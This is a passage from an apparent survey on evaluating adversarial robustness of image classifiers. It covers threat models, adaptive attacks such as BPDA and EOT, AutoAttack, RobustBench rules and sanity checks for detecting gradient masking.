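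The difference between 0.031 and 8/255 is small, but its effect on accuracy can exceed the gap between nearby entries. TRADES, in 67th place, has 84.92% clean accuracy and 53.08% robust accuracy at 0.031. Its accuracy falls by about four points per brightness step on average, so the missing tenth of a step would lower it by roughly another 0.4 points. A model two places lower is only 0.24 points behind, with 52.84% at the full 8/255. The estimate is rough because accuracy does not fall at a constant rate, but it suggests that the two models could swap places under the same budget.

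The rounding matters more if the attacker must save the result as an ordinary 8-bit image. Pixel values are then whole numbers, so a budget of 7.905 allows each value to change by at most 7. Attacks in research code usually work with fractional values and avoid this loss.

### A claim that others can test

A paper on robust training has to describe the attacker fully. To support the claim that the training method caused the improvement, it also has to report whatever else could have caused it. The RobustBench entries show how large those other effects can be.

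| Same in both models | Difference | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Method and architecture (WideResNet-70-16) | With or without extra training data | 65.87% or 57.14% |
| Method and 100 million synthetic images | Large or small network (WideResNet-70-16 or PreActResNet-18) | 66.10% or 58.50% |
| Method and architecture (WideResNet-34-10) | CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 | 57.30% or 31.13% |

Extra data and a larger network each add seven to nine points here, far more than the gains claimed for most new training methods. Croce and colleagues highlight extra data on the leaderboard because it gives a clear advantage in both clean and robust accuracy. But the extra data column does not cover synthetic images, which are generated by another model for training. The top CIFAR-10 entry in April 2026 used 300 million of them and still has a cross in that column; they are mentioned only in a note. "No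 extra data" is therefore ambiguous unless the paper says whether generated images count as extra data.

With these details, "our model is robust to attacks" might become the following claim, in which the percentages are invented:

> Our WideResNet-28-10 correctly classifies at least 55% of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images against any untargeted attacker who knows the whole system, including its weights, and changes no pixel value by more than 8/255 on a scale from 0 to 1. We trained it on the 50,000 standard training images, with no extra or synthetic data. The same architecture, trained on the same data with TRADES, scores 52% under the strongest attack we know of.

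A critic can refute the first sentence by producing allowed changes that leave the model wrong on more than 4,500 images. The main way to find such changes is an attack designed for this defence. Anyone can then check that the changes are allowed by subtracting each original image from its altered version and looking for the largest difference.

### Attacks outside the stated threat model

A critic might fool this model by rotating the images slightly. Rotation moves edges, so many pixels change by far more than 8/255. The claim does not cover such images, and an attack outside the stated threat model does not refute a claim, although it may show that the defence has little practical value.

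Athalye and colleagues followed this rule when they attacked the ICLR 2018 defences. They noted that imperceptible adversarial examples are often easy to find if the attacker may exceed the stated budget. They kept to each paper's own threat model, so their attacks showed that the original claims were wrong, not just narrow. They also found that training only on ℓ∞ examples gives limited robustness under other distance measures, but did not count this against Mądry and colleagues, who had made no claim about those measures.

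Authors who want this protection have to give up the broader claim. If a paper claims a general improvement in robustness, rotations are a fair test, and Carlini and colleagues recommend trying them along with shifted images, common image corruptions and random noise. They also want authors to justify any norm bound and, where the purpose is security, to describe a realistic attacker. Otherwise a team could choose a bound so small that its claim is true but uninteresting.

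### The dispute over norm bounds

Few real attackers have a reason to keep every pixel within eight brightness steps of its original value. A spammer trying to get a picture past a filter can change it visibly, as long as people still understand the message. Carlini and colleagues themselves call norm-bounded threat models "highly limited". Researchers disagree about whether to keep using them.

Critics want researchers to study changes that occur in practice. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) proposes a "paradigm shift" from norm-bounded changes to models of natural variation, such as different lighting or weather. These changes are visible to people and may alter almost every pixel by more than the usual budget. A camera system's accuracy under perturbations of up to 8/255 per pixel is therefore little direct evidence of how well it will work in heavy rain.

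Carlini and colleagues defend norm bounds mainly as a necessary test. They argue that a model that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail in more realistic threat models. This is convincing when the attacker can edit the image file, since anyone who can make large changes can also make small ones. It is less convincing when the attacker can only put a sticker on a road sign and cannot control individual pixels. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere that research on adversarial examples often rests on an unstated assumption that the attacker has direct access to the model's input.

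People who favor norm bounds also value them for their precision. A norm bound defines robustness in a way that researchers could in principle compute, whereas "realistic changes" leaves them to argue about which changes count. A worst-case test can also reveal failures that random testing would miss. If a system fails on one in a billion inputs, a million random tests have only about a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

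There is some evidence that progress on norm-bounded robustness carries over to other conditions. Croce and colleagues found that models with higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 also tended to be more accurate on corrupted images and on images from other sources. But those models often had higher clean accuracy too, so robustness may not be the cause. Robust training also made many models worse at recognising when an image belonged to none of their classes. Croce and colleagues call robustness to small norm-bounded changes "necessary but not sufficient", and warn that a good score on their leaderboard does not guarantee safety in the real world.

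The norm-bounded attacker remains the default in newer applications. *Capability and Robustness Cannot Both Be Free* (2026) studies models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements, and describes ℓ∞-bounded PGD as the "field-standard threat model and a conservative safety baseline". It is conservative because it lets the attacker choose the worst value within the bound for every pixel. But the analysis excludes shifts in the kind of images the robot receives, which could include the unfamiliar lighting and weather that worry critics.

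Recent work on language models has strengthened the case for well-defined threat models, even among researchers who think little of the small-perturbation one. *Position* (2025) argues that research on attacks against language models is making no progress. It calls robustness to small perturbations a "toy" problem on which progress has been slow, but considers the newer problems worse because they are less clearly defined and harder to evaluate. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) similarly credits the older leaderboards, which predefined the attack settings, with making evaluations reliable and results comparable.

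These arguments support norm bounds as a way to compare training methods. If two networks have the same architecture, training data and budget, a difference in true robust accuracy at 8/255 is meaningful even if no real attacker would respect that limit. A paper that also claims its model would be safer in a car or a spam filter needs a second threat model, based on what an attacker could do in that setting, and a separate test.

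## Adaptive attacks and standard attack suites

If the threat model lets the attacker know how a defence works, the evaluation has to include an attack that uses this knowledge. All three robustness guidelines call for such an adaptive attack, but designing a good one takes time and skill. Many papers instead rely on AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that anyone can run without tuning, but this is enough only for some defences.

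### What an adaptive attack involves

An adaptive attack has to cover every step from the input image to the final label. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes a defence that compresses and reconstructs an image before classifying it. Its designers created adversarial examples for a network without the compression step and showed that compression made most of them harmless. They claimed over 75% accuracy on handwritten digits even if the attacker changes 55 pixels. Tramèr and colleagues applied an existing attack to the compression and the network together. The median image needed changes to 14.8 pixels, compared with 15 for an undefended network, so the defence had no measurable benefit.

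The attack also needs a loss that suits the defence, because PGD helps the attacker only if a higher loss means the image is closer to fooling the system. Cross-entropy usually works for ordinary classifiers, but it can fail if the defence computes its class scores in an unusual way or if a detector also has to accept the image.

The remaining work is tuning the attack. Another defence, which combined many small networks, had a claimed accuracy of 57% on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 0.031. Its code passed the scores through functions that cancelled out mathematically but made the gradients numerically unstable. Tramèr and colleagues removed those functions and changed the loss, which brought accuracy below 20%. They then aimed the attack at each of the nine wrong classes in turn, started it from five random points per class, and counted it as successful if it worked at any step, even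 if later steps undid the success. Accuracy fell below 5%. These last changes are not specific to this defence, but a team that left them out could have reported an accuracy several times too high.

Mistakes in the attack code can have the same effect. The evaluation of a third defence used its designers' own PGD code, which left out the sign function that makes every step the same size. Tramèr and colleagues became suspicious because this attack succeeded 8.5% of the time with cross-entropy and over 32% with another common loss, when the two success rates usually differ by a few points at most.

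### Missing and random gradients

Some defences contain a step that has no usable gradient. Thermometer encoding, one of the ICLR 2018 defences, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, a value of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Raising the pixel to 0.67 leaves the row unchanged, so the gradient is zero, but raising it to 0.71 turns another zero into a one.

Athalye and colleagues introduced a way around this called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the image through the real defence to get its output, but substitutes a smooth function for the problematic step when computing the gradient. For thermometer encoding, they replaced each jump from zero to one with a ramp. Many other defences clean up the image before classifying it, and a cleaned image looks much like the original. The attacker can then pretend that the cleaning step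 does nothing:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\,\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \;\approx\; \nabla_x f(x)\,\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

Here g is the cleaning step, f is the classifier and x̂ is the current image. The attacker cleans the image, computes the classifier's gradient at the cleaned version, and uses that gradient to change the uncleaned image. Because each step is slightly inaccurate, BPDA often needs more iterations than an ordinary attack. Athalye and colleagues also tried using the smooth substitute to compute the output, but this worked much worse or not at all.

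Other defences make random choices whenever they classify an image, so the gradient changes from one run to the next. Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over several random draws:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\, f(t(x)) = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\, \nabla_x f(t(x)) \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x f(t_i(x))$$

where t is a random transformation from the distribution T, and n is the number of draws. One ICLR 2018 defence randomly switched off parts of the network. Its designers had tested it with a single gradient step based on a single draw. Athalye and colleagues averaged ten draws at each of many steps, and accuracy at a budget of 0.031 fell to 0%.

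Tramèr and colleagues warn that neither technique works automatically, because BPDA needs a step that is already almost differentiable and EOT fails if the attack has the wrong objective. One detector they attacked rejects an image if random noise changes its class scores in an unusual way. Its designers tested it with PGD and EOT together and still claimed to detect 71.4% of attacks. PGD's images were detectable because they made the model far more confident in the wrong class than an ordinary image would. Tramèr and colleagues instead used PGD to match the scores of an unmodified image from another class, while still averaging over the noise. Every attacked image then fooled the classifier, and the detector caught none of them.

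### The ICLR 2018 defences

Athalye and colleagues fully broke six of the nine ICLR 2018 defences and partially broke a seventh, mainly using BPDA, EOT and a third technique for defences that run an optimisation procedure on each image. The seventh used an image generator to rebuild handwritten digits before classifying them, and still had 55% accuracy after the attack. The remaining two used adversarial training and did not depend on gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues could not reduce either one's accuracy below the claimed figure.

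The evidence against some of the broken defences was already in their own papers. Thermometer encoding, combined with adversarial training, had a claimed accuracy of 80% under its designers' white-box attack. But they had also found that adversarial examples made for a different model, without access to the defended one, reduced accuracy to 67%, so the white-box attack must have been missing many adversarial examples. A later attack, BPDA, reduced accuracy to 30%.

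### Thirteen defences with adaptive evaluations

By 2020, almost every new defence paper included an adaptive attack, so Tramèr and colleagues asked whether these newer evaluations were good enough. They chose thirteen defences accepted at ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS, each with a claim of white-box robustness, and published the results for all of them. All thirteen were substantially less robust than claimed, and most gave no protection at all. Twelve of the thirteen design teams replied when contacted, and all twelve confirmed the results.

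Tramèr and colleagues picked the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas and avoided including two that they expected to fail in the same way, so the result doesn't measure what share of all published defences would fail. It does show that readers can't rely on a defence just because its designers ran an adaptive attack and a leading conference accepted the paper. The new attacks used only well-known techniques. A common mistake among the designers was to copy an attack that had broken an older defence without adapting it to the new one.

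Two of the thirteen cases involved new training methods, and they show how much a missing adaptive attack can differ from a slightly wrong one.

### A new training loss

The first of these methods replaces cross-entropy during training. It fixes a target point μ for each class and trains a network g to place every image near the target for its class. The model then assigns a new image to the class with the nearest target.

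The designers tested this model with standard attacks, such as PGD with cross-entropy, and did not develop one specifically for it. To run these attacks, they used the negative distance to each target as a class score and converted the scores into probabilities in the usual way. CIFAR-10 accuracy was 24% at a perturbation budget of 0.031, far above the near-zero accuracy of an ordinary network.

Tramèr and colleagues first looked at the scores. The highest was usually near 0 and the others near −200, a gap large enough to cause the vanishing gradients described in the first section. They divided the scores by a large constant, which had broken an older defence with similar scores, and accuracy under attack fell to 18%. The division doesn't change the model's answers, so the original attack could not have been working properly.

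They then stopped using probabilities altogether. Since the model simply picks the nearest target, the attack can try to move the image towards a wrong one by minimising

$$L(x') = \lVert g(x') - \mu_i \rVert_2^2$$

for each wrong class i in turn. Accuracy fell below 0.5%. The published theory behind the defence is complicated, but the attack only had to deal with the simple rule the model uses to choose a label.

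### One detector per class

The second method is asymmetrical adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues at first thought its designers had done everything right, and expected the defence to withstand their attacks. The method trains a separate detector for each class. The "dog" detector, for example, learns to give high scores to real dogs and low scores to attacked images of anything else. In one version, an ordinary classifier chooses a label, and the system rejects the image if the detector for that label gives a low score. The other version has no separate classifier and chooses the class whose detector gives the highest score.

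The designers built an adaptive attack. For the first version, it changed the image until the classifier chose a wrong label, then increased the highest score among the wrong classes' detectors. But only the detector for the chosen label determines whether the system rejects the image. If the classifier labels the image "truck", raising the "cat" detector's score uses up part of the perturbation budget, and the system still rejects the image.

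The attack on the second version had a similar flaw, because it increased the highest wrong score and ignored the right one. Suppose the "dog" detector gives a picture of a dog a score of 4 and the "cat" detector gives it 2. Raising both scores by 3 increases the attack's loss from 2 to 5, but the system still answers "dog". Tramèr and colleagues call such a loss inconsistent because even a perfect optimiser could maximise it without fooling the system.

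Their replacement attack targets one wrong class at a time. Against the first version, it makes the classifier predict that class and then raises the score of that class's detector. Against the second, it raises the target class's detector score above all the others and then keeps raising it. They ran 100 PGD steps for each of the nine wrong classes and kept the best result. With the threshold set so that the system wrongly rejected 5% of clean images, robust accuracy fell from 30% to 11% for the first version and from 55% to 37% for the second.

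The remaining figures are probably close to the true values, because doubling the number of steps and using ten random starting points lowered accuracy by only about one more percentage point. So the method has some real robustness, but the second version's 37% is below what ordinary adversarial training achieves.

### When adversarial training becomes less effective

Many papers combine a new defence with adversarial training and claim that the combination is stronger than either alone. Tramèr and colleagues found that several such combinations were weaker than adversarial training alone. Athalye and colleagues had earlier found the same for thermometer encoding. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracies at budgets of about 8/255.

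| Defence combined with adversarial training | Claimed | Re-measured | Adversarial training alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | 80% | 30% | 47% |
| ME-Net | About 50% | 32% | Over 40% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 50.0% | 0.16% | Higher (no figure given) |

This happens when the added defence makes the attack used during training ineffective. The model then trains on weak examples and never learns to handle strong ones. If the designers also evaluate the finished model with this attack, it looks robust.

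ME-Net deletes random pixels from an image and reconstructs them before classification. When it was combined with adversarial training, the training attack used BPDA but did not average gradients over the random deletions. When Tramèr and colleagues averaged 40 gradients per step, accuracy fell from 50% to 32%. They think the weak training attack is probably why the combination did worse than adversarial training alone.

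k-Winners-Take-All (k-WTA) does much more damage. In each layer of the network, it keeps the largest outputs and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which outputs survive, so the loss jumps up and down and the gradient at any one point says little about what happens nearby. The designers intended this, since they wanted to make gradients useless to an attacker. Tramèr and colleagues estimated the general slope of the loss from 20,000 random changes to the image at each step. After 100 steps, the adversarially trained model classified almost nothing correctly.

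A paper that claims a gain from combining adversarial training with a new component needs to compare the combination with adversarial training alone, using the same architecture and the strongest attack available for each model. Without that comparison, readers can't tell whether the new component made the model more robust or only weakened the attack.

### How AutoAttack works

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack because even authors who tried to follow the 2019 checklist could end up with a poor evaluation. They blamed the lack of a reliable test that did not need tuning for every new defence. AutoAttack consists of four attacks:

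- **APGD with cross-entropy**, a version of PGD that sets its own step size.
- **APGD with the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss**, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn.
- **FAB**, which looks for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, also aimed at nine wrong classes.
- **Square Attack**, a black-box attack that tries random changes and keeps those that help, with up to 5,000 queries per image.

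The first three use the model's gradients and run for 100 iterations at a time. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

APGD removes the need to choose a step size. It starts with steps of twice the budget so that it can explore the whole allowed range. It then checks its progress at set points, the first after 22 of the 100 iterations. It halves the step size and returns to the best image found so far if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps increased the loss, or if neither the step size nor the best loss has changed since the last check.

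The DLR loss deals with the scaling problem from the first section, where multiplying all scores by 100 made the cross-entropy gradient vanish. In its basic form, it is

$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{s_{\text{wrong}} - s_{\text{true}}}{s_{\text{1st}} - s_{\text{3rd}}}$$

The numerator is the highest score among the other classes minus the true class's score, and the denominator is the gap between the highest and third-highest scores overall. If the scores are 5, 3 and 1 and the first class is correct, the loss is (3 − 5)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying all the scores by 100 gives −200/400, which is also −0.5, so rescaling the scores doesn't change the attack's gradient.

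Using several attacks matters because each can fail badly on some model. On one CIFAR-10 defence, APGD with cross-entropy left accuracy at 89.48%, while APGD with the DLR loss reduced it to 0%. APGD with the DLR loss was the most reliable of the four attacks, staying within 12 percentage points of the best attack on every model.

### What AutoAttack found

Croce and Hein retested published models at the perturbation budgets used in the original papers. They used the designers' models where they could get them, and otherwise trained new ones with the released code.

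| Type of model | Results retested | Below published figure | Lower by more than 10 points | Lower by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | 49 | 48 | 13 | 8 |
| Randomised | 9 | 9 | 7 | 2 |

The median drop for the deterministic models was about four points, so a typical paper overstated its result modestly, though a minority were badly wrong. Some of the smaller differences may have arisen because a few of the published figures came from only part of the test set. In the one case where AutoAttack did not lower the published figure, its result was within 0.03 points of that figure. The original evaluation in that paper used a form of PGD with 200 iterations from 180 starting points, which takes far more computation than AutoAttack.

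Some of the large drops reversed the ranking of methods. One CIFAR-10 model had a published robust accuracy of 68.7%, over 20 points higher than the 47.04% reported for Mądry and colleagues' older model. Under AutoAttack, the newer model scored 36.45%, below the older model's 44.04%.

### RobustBench's rules

RobustBench uses AutoAttack as its standard test, but Croce and colleagues only accept models that AutoAttack can test reliably. They exclude three kinds of defence:

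- models whose gradients are generally zero, for example because they round the input to a few levels;
- models that make random choices when classifying an image;
- models that run an optimisation procedure for every image they classify.

They say that defences of these kinds often make gradient-based attacks harder without improving robustness much. They admit that the rules may bias the leaderboard, and promise to relax them if someone develops a reliable standard test for such models. The exclusion of randomised defences is stricter than the original AutoAttack paper, in which Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients per step and called AutoAttack suitable for these defences too. Croce and colleagues later pointed out that such averaging is sometimes not enough.

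New entries also need a checkpoint, which the designers may share privately, and a public paper that describes the method. The organisers run AutoAttack themselves instead of relying on the designers' figures. They can temporarily accept an entry without a checkpoint, but they mark it as unverified and may remove it later.

The leaderboard separately lists the lowest accuracy anyone has found for each model with any attack. For the leading models, this differs very little from accuracy under AutoAttack. In 2021, the top CIFAR-10 model at 8/255 had 66.58% accuracy under AutoAttack and 66.56% when its designers added another attack. By 2026, the top score had risen to 75.28%.

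### When AutoAttack is enough

In most papers on robust training, the finished model is an ordinary deterministic network that differs from a standard one only in its weights, so an adaptive attack has no extra component to target. The attacker still has to choose a good loss, step size and set of target classes, but AutoAttack does much of this automatically.

A model trained to be provably robust gives a rare chance to check AutoAttack against a guarantee. For one such model, Croce and Hein report a proven accuracy of at least 93.32% on handwritten digits when each pixel can change by up to 0.3. AutoAttack measured 93.96%, so it overestimated the true robust accuracy by at most 0.64 points. This is only one model on an easy dataset, and nobody has comparable proofs for the leading CIFAR-10 models. For those, the best evidence that AutoAttack is accurate is that additional strong attacks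 lower its figure very little.

AutoAttack is less reliable for models with unusual components, even if the models meet RobustBench's rules. It reduced a k-WTA model's accuracy from the published 52.4% to 18.50%, which disproved the original claim. Croce and colleagues then reduced it to 7.40% simply by running Square Attack from 30 starting points instead of one, so AutoAttack had still overestimated the model's robustness.

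They noticed the problem because Square Attack, which uses no gradients, had done over ten points better than the gradient-based attacks. AutoAttack now prints a warning if Square Attack lowers robust accuracy more than 0.2 points further than the gradient-based attacks did. It also warns if a model breaks one of RobustBench's three rules. A paper that reports an AutoAttack figure should say whether any warnings appeared, since each one means the model may need an adaptive attack.

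The absence of a warning is weaker evidence, because the first warning appears only if Square Attack finds adversarial examples that the other attacks missed. A defence that stops all four attacks doesn't trigger it. AutoAttack also can't be used directly on systems that reject suspicious images, such as the detectors described above, because the attacker has to fool the detector as well as the classifier.

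### The case for and against fixed suites

Tramèr and colleagues argue that no tool, however sophisticated, can automate adaptive attacks. They point out that, for any given attack, someone can build a defence that stops it without being robust. They had tested four of the same defences as Croce and Hein. On two of these, AutoAttack only partly succeeded, while the attacks by Tramèr and colleagues broke the defence completely. They want a paper's main evaluation to consist entirely of adaptive attacks, with standard attack results in an appendix.

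Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as the minimum test for any new defence, not as a replacement for adaptive attacks. The thirteen case studies support this, because the designers of almost all those defences had tried an adaptive attack and got it wrong. A standard suite at least guarantees a known level of effort, which is useful because the quality of an adaptive attack depends on its designers and readers often can't judge it from the paper.

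Standard suites also get used more than custom attacks. An earlier website, RobustML, collected robustness claims and relied on volunteers to test them with their own attacks, but Croce and colleagues say too few people did so for the site to give a complete picture. A leaderboard that runs the same attack on every entry avoids this problem. It also makes comparisons between training methods fairer, because when every team designs its own attack, the team that tries least hard to break its model can report the highest accuracy.

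Once a standard attack suite is widely known, designers can tune their defences to it, deliberately or not. Croce and colleagues invite outside researchers to submit adaptive attacks partly for this reason. The two approaches work best together because AutoAttack gives a baseline that is comparable across papers, while an adaptive attack targets weaknesses specific to the new method. If the adaptive attack does worse than AutoAttack, the designers should strengthen the adaptive attack before drawing any conclusions. For an ordinary adversarially trained network, the adaptive part can be fairly small, such as inspecting the class scores and trying other losses and more starting points. A defence with a detector, a random step or a new kind of layer needs an attack designed from scratch.

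### Stronger and cheaper suites

Researchers have also tried to improve on AutoAttack's fixed design. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) uses an algorithm to determine how to combine AutoAttack's components.

Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, object that AutoAttack measures robustness at a single budget, doesn't show how close it came to the worst case, and doesn't let users trade accuracy for computing time. They use attacks that look for the smallest successful change to each image instead of attacking at a fixed budget. If the smallest change found is 5/255 for one image and 11/255 for another, then at a budget of 8/255 the attack succeeds on the first image but not the second. One set of results therefore gives the model's accuracy at every budget, which makes it easy to draw the curve requested in the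 2019 checklist.

To build a suite, Scionis and colleagues start with a large pool of attacks and a limit on the total number of queries (here, computations of the model's output or gradient). Within this limit, an algorithm repeatedly gives queries to whichever attack brings the largest improvement per added query. They judge each suite by how close it comes to the result of running the entire pool, over the whole range of query limits.

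They tested the suites on 13 defences not used to build them. For ℓ2 perturbations, a suite with 4,000 queries matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of the 13, although AutoAttack used up to 7,566 queries. For ℓ∞ perturbations, the usual setting for papers on robust training, their suites matched or beat AutoAttack on up to 10 of the 13, so each suite still fell behind it on at least three.

The results on rankings from Scionis and colleagues matter more for claims of improvement. When they varied the ℓ2 budget on CIFAR-10, 17 defences moved by at least five places in the AutoAttack ranking. When they varied the ℓ∞ budget on ImageNet, all ten models moved by at least two places. A method that ranks above others at 8/255 may therefore rank below them at 4/255 or 12/255, even if every measurement is accurate.

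The new suites do not resolve the objection that adaptive attacks need a human designer. Scionis and colleagues can measure how far a suite falls short of their full pool of attacks, but not how far the pool falls short of the true worst case. If a new defence stops every attack in the pool, a suite built from those attacks will also overestimate its robustness.

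## Sanity checks on the attack

Authors need to check that their attack works, whether it is AutoAttack or one they designed. They cannot compare it with the true worst case, which nobody knows, but they can compare attacks with one another. Some attacks should always do at least as well as others. If a supposedly stronger attack does worse, it has missed adversarial examples that the weaker one found. Most of these checks take only a few extra runs, and a reader can do several from a paper's results table.

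### The basic checks

A multi-step attack such as PGD should beat a single-step attack such as FGSM, because it can correct its direction along the way. If a model is more accurate under PGD than under FGSM, PGD is probably set up wrongly. Carlini and colleagues suggest plotting the loss on a single image after every step. The loss should move mostly in the attacker's favour, and if it doesn't, a smaller step size may help.

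A larger budget should make the attack succeed more often, because every change allowed at 8/255 is also allowed at 16/255. If accuracy is 50% at the smaller budget and 55% at the larger one, at least five images in every hundred have a known adversarial example that the second attack missed. Small reversals occur even in careful work. *When Normalization Selects the Sign* (2026), a study of quantum machine learning models, ran PGD separately at each budget and found that the loss rose steadily with the budget in only 35 of 40 cases. The usual remedy is to carry over the examples found at smaller budgets. This removes any reversals from the curve, including those that would have revealed a problem, so authors should also keep the separate runs, as that study did.

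A very large budget should reduce accuracy to the level of guessing or below. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and a budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn any picture into the same plain grey square. The model has to give every grey square the same label, so with ten equally common classes it is right 10% of the time. A working attack therefore reduces accuracy to 10% or lower. With no limit, accuracy should be 0%, because the attacker can replace the image with one from another class. The voting classifier in the first section, which kept 16% accuracy at a budget covering the full pixel range, failed this check.

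Whether a perturbation budget is very large depends on the data. Carlini and colleagues point out that a budget of 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable, whereas people can often still read a handwritten digit at 0.3. They also note that the median ℓ2 distance from a digit image to the nearest image of a different digit is less than 9, so a claim of robustness beyond that distance cannot be true.

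White-box attacks should beat black-box attacks, since an attacker who knows the weights can always ignore them. When an attack without gradients does better, Carlini and colleagues consider this strong evidence of gradient masking. They recommend looking for what the images that only the black-box attack broke have in common. The same comparison applies to adversarial examples made on a different model and to random noise. For noise, they suggest trying a few hundred thousand random changes on each of about a hundred images. Random changes rarely fool a model, so an attack that misses examples found this way has a serious flaw.

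This comparison means little unless the black-box attack is reasonably strong. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) compares PGD with SPSA, an attack that estimates the gradient from the model's outputs at random nearby points. SPSA did worse than PGD on every type of model except one, and the paper concludes that the others have no gradient masking. But SPSA used only 16 samples per estimate, on images with 784 pixels. PGD could beat an attack with such rough estimates even if its own gradients were fairly poor.

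Finally, doubling the number of attack iterations should barely change the measured accuracy. If accuracy drops noticeably between 100 and 200 steps, 100 steps were too few and the accuracy reported at that point is too high. Carlini and colleagues expect white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with a budget of 8/255 to converge within 100 or 1,000 steps when each step is one brightness level, but they also cite a case that needed a million steps. Black-box attacks may take more than 100,000 queries.

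Authors sometimes conclude too much from this last check. *MemLoss* (2025), which proposes a variant of adversarial training, reports that more PGD steps and random starting points lowered accuracy only slightly, and takes this as a sign that there is no gradient masking. But accuracy would also barely change if the attack's gradient were zero from the start. The paper also reports AutoAttack results, which are better evidence.

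### A results table that fails two checks

The figures below are invented. They describe a CIFAR-10 model whose designers claim 58% robust accuracy at 8/255. In every PGD run, the step size is a quarter of the budget.

| Attack | Budget | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 86% |
| Random noise, 10,000 tries per image | 8/255 | 81% |
| FGSM | 8/255 | 65% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 8/255 | 58% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 8/255 | 57% |
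| PGD, 20 steps | 16/255 | 49% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 128/255 | 31% |
| Square Attack, 5,000 queries | 8/255 | 44% |

Much of the table looks consistent with a working attack. PGD beats FGSM and random noise, accuracy falls as the budget grows, and 20 extra steps lower accuracy by only one point. If a paper reported only the rows for FGSM and PGD at 8/255, a reviewer would have no reason to suspect a problem.

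The first failure is the 31% accuracy at 128/255, a budget that lets the attacker turn every image grey and reduce accuracy to 10%. The step size here grows with the budget, which rules out one innocent explanation. With a fixed step size of 2/255, 20 steps could have moved a pixel by only 40/255, so the attack could not have used the whole budget.

The second failure is Square Attack's 44% result. Out of every 100 images, it broke at least 14 that PGD missed, without using gradients. Both failures suggest that the model's gradients are misleading PGD. Doubling the number of steps made almost no difference, so too few steps can't be the main cause.

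The designers should check the class scores first. If the highest score is hundreds above the rest, the cross-entropy gradient has probably vanished, and an attack using the DLR loss or rescaled scores should work better. If the scores look normal, they could check whether the loss jumps between nearly identical images. If it does, averaging gradients may help. A repaired white-box attack should bring accuracy below 44% at 8/255 and close to zero at 128/255. Until they have one, they can claim at most 44% at 8/255, which is probably still too high because Square Attack had a limited number of queries.

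### Counting image by image

Suppose a model classifies 100 test images correctly. Attack A fools it on images 1 to 40, and attack B fools it on images 21 to 60. Each attack alone leaves 60% accuracy, so a paper that reports only its best attack would report 60%. But images 1 to 60 all have a known adversarial example, so the robust accuracy is at most 40%.

The rule is that an image counts as robust only if every attack on it fails. If c(x, a) is 1 when the model classifies image x correctly after attack a, and 0 otherwise, the right calculation for N images is

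$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\min_{a}\,c(x,a) \qquad\text{and not}\qquad \min_{a}\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}c(x,a)$$

The same rule applies to repeated runs of one attack from different starting points. The difference between the two calculations depends on how much the attacks overlap. If B, like A, had broken images 1 to 40, both calculations would give 60%.

Averages can also hide a failed sanity check. Suppose the results table shows 60% for both PGD and a black-box attack. The black-box attack doesn't appear to be ahead, but it may have broken 20 images that PGD missed. Carlini and colleagues therefore want authors to compare the two kinds of attack on each image, and say there should be very few images on which only the gradient-free attack succeeds.

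Combining the attacks also helps when comparing two defences. Papers sometimes report that one defence is more robust against attack X and the other against attack Y. Carlini and colleagues call such results "not useful", because a real attacker would use whichever attack works on each image.

### The masked TRADES models

Comparing white-box with black-box attacks also exposed the masking in the unstable TRADES run from the first section. Li and colleagues report that the unstable run had 28.7% accuracy under ten-step PGD and 12.2% under Square Attack. For the regular run, the figures were 24.4% and 24.3%.

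The black-box Square Attack also slightly beat PGD in the regular run, because ten-step PGD is a weak attack. A stronger gradient-based attack, APGD with the DLR loss, reduced that model's accuracy to 21.3%. Li and colleagues therefore counted a run as unstable only if Square Attack beat PGD by at least eight points.

A stronger white-box attack would also have hinted at the problem. APGD with cross-entropy lowered the unstable run's accuracy from 28.7% to 19.2%, but lowered the regular run's by only half a point. Using APGD alone would still have overstated the unstable run's robustness, since 19.2% is nearly twice its 10.4% accuracy under AutoAttack.

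Masking occurred much more often under some settings than others. The table shows the number of unstable runs out of ten on CIFAR-100 at a learning rate of 0.1. β is the weight of the TRADES penalty in the training loss.

| β | Batch size 128 | Batch size 256 | Batch size 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A lower learning rate helped in some cases. With β at 3 and a batch size of 128, reducing the rate from 0.1 to 0.01 cut the number of unstable runs from ten to zero. On CIFAR-10, only one of 18 runs was unstable, at the lowest β. But lowering the learning rate during training, as many researchers do, did not prevent instability at β = 1. All three such runs on CIFAR-100 were unstable, averaging 28.8% accuracy under PGD and 4.8% under AutoAttack.

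Li and colleagues attribute the masking to the attack used during training. That attack tries to make the outputs on the clean and attacked images differ, while the penalty pushes them together, and the model can overfit to this particular attack. In one unstable run, accuracy on the attacked training images temporarily rose above accuracy on the clean ones. An effective attack would not raise accuracy, and watching for this takes little effort.

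Choosing checkpoints by PGD accuracy makes the problem worse. Li and colleagues tested their models with ten-step PGD after every epoch and kept the highest-scoring checkpoint. This rule favours checkpoints with masked gradients, even though some runs recovered by themselves later in training.

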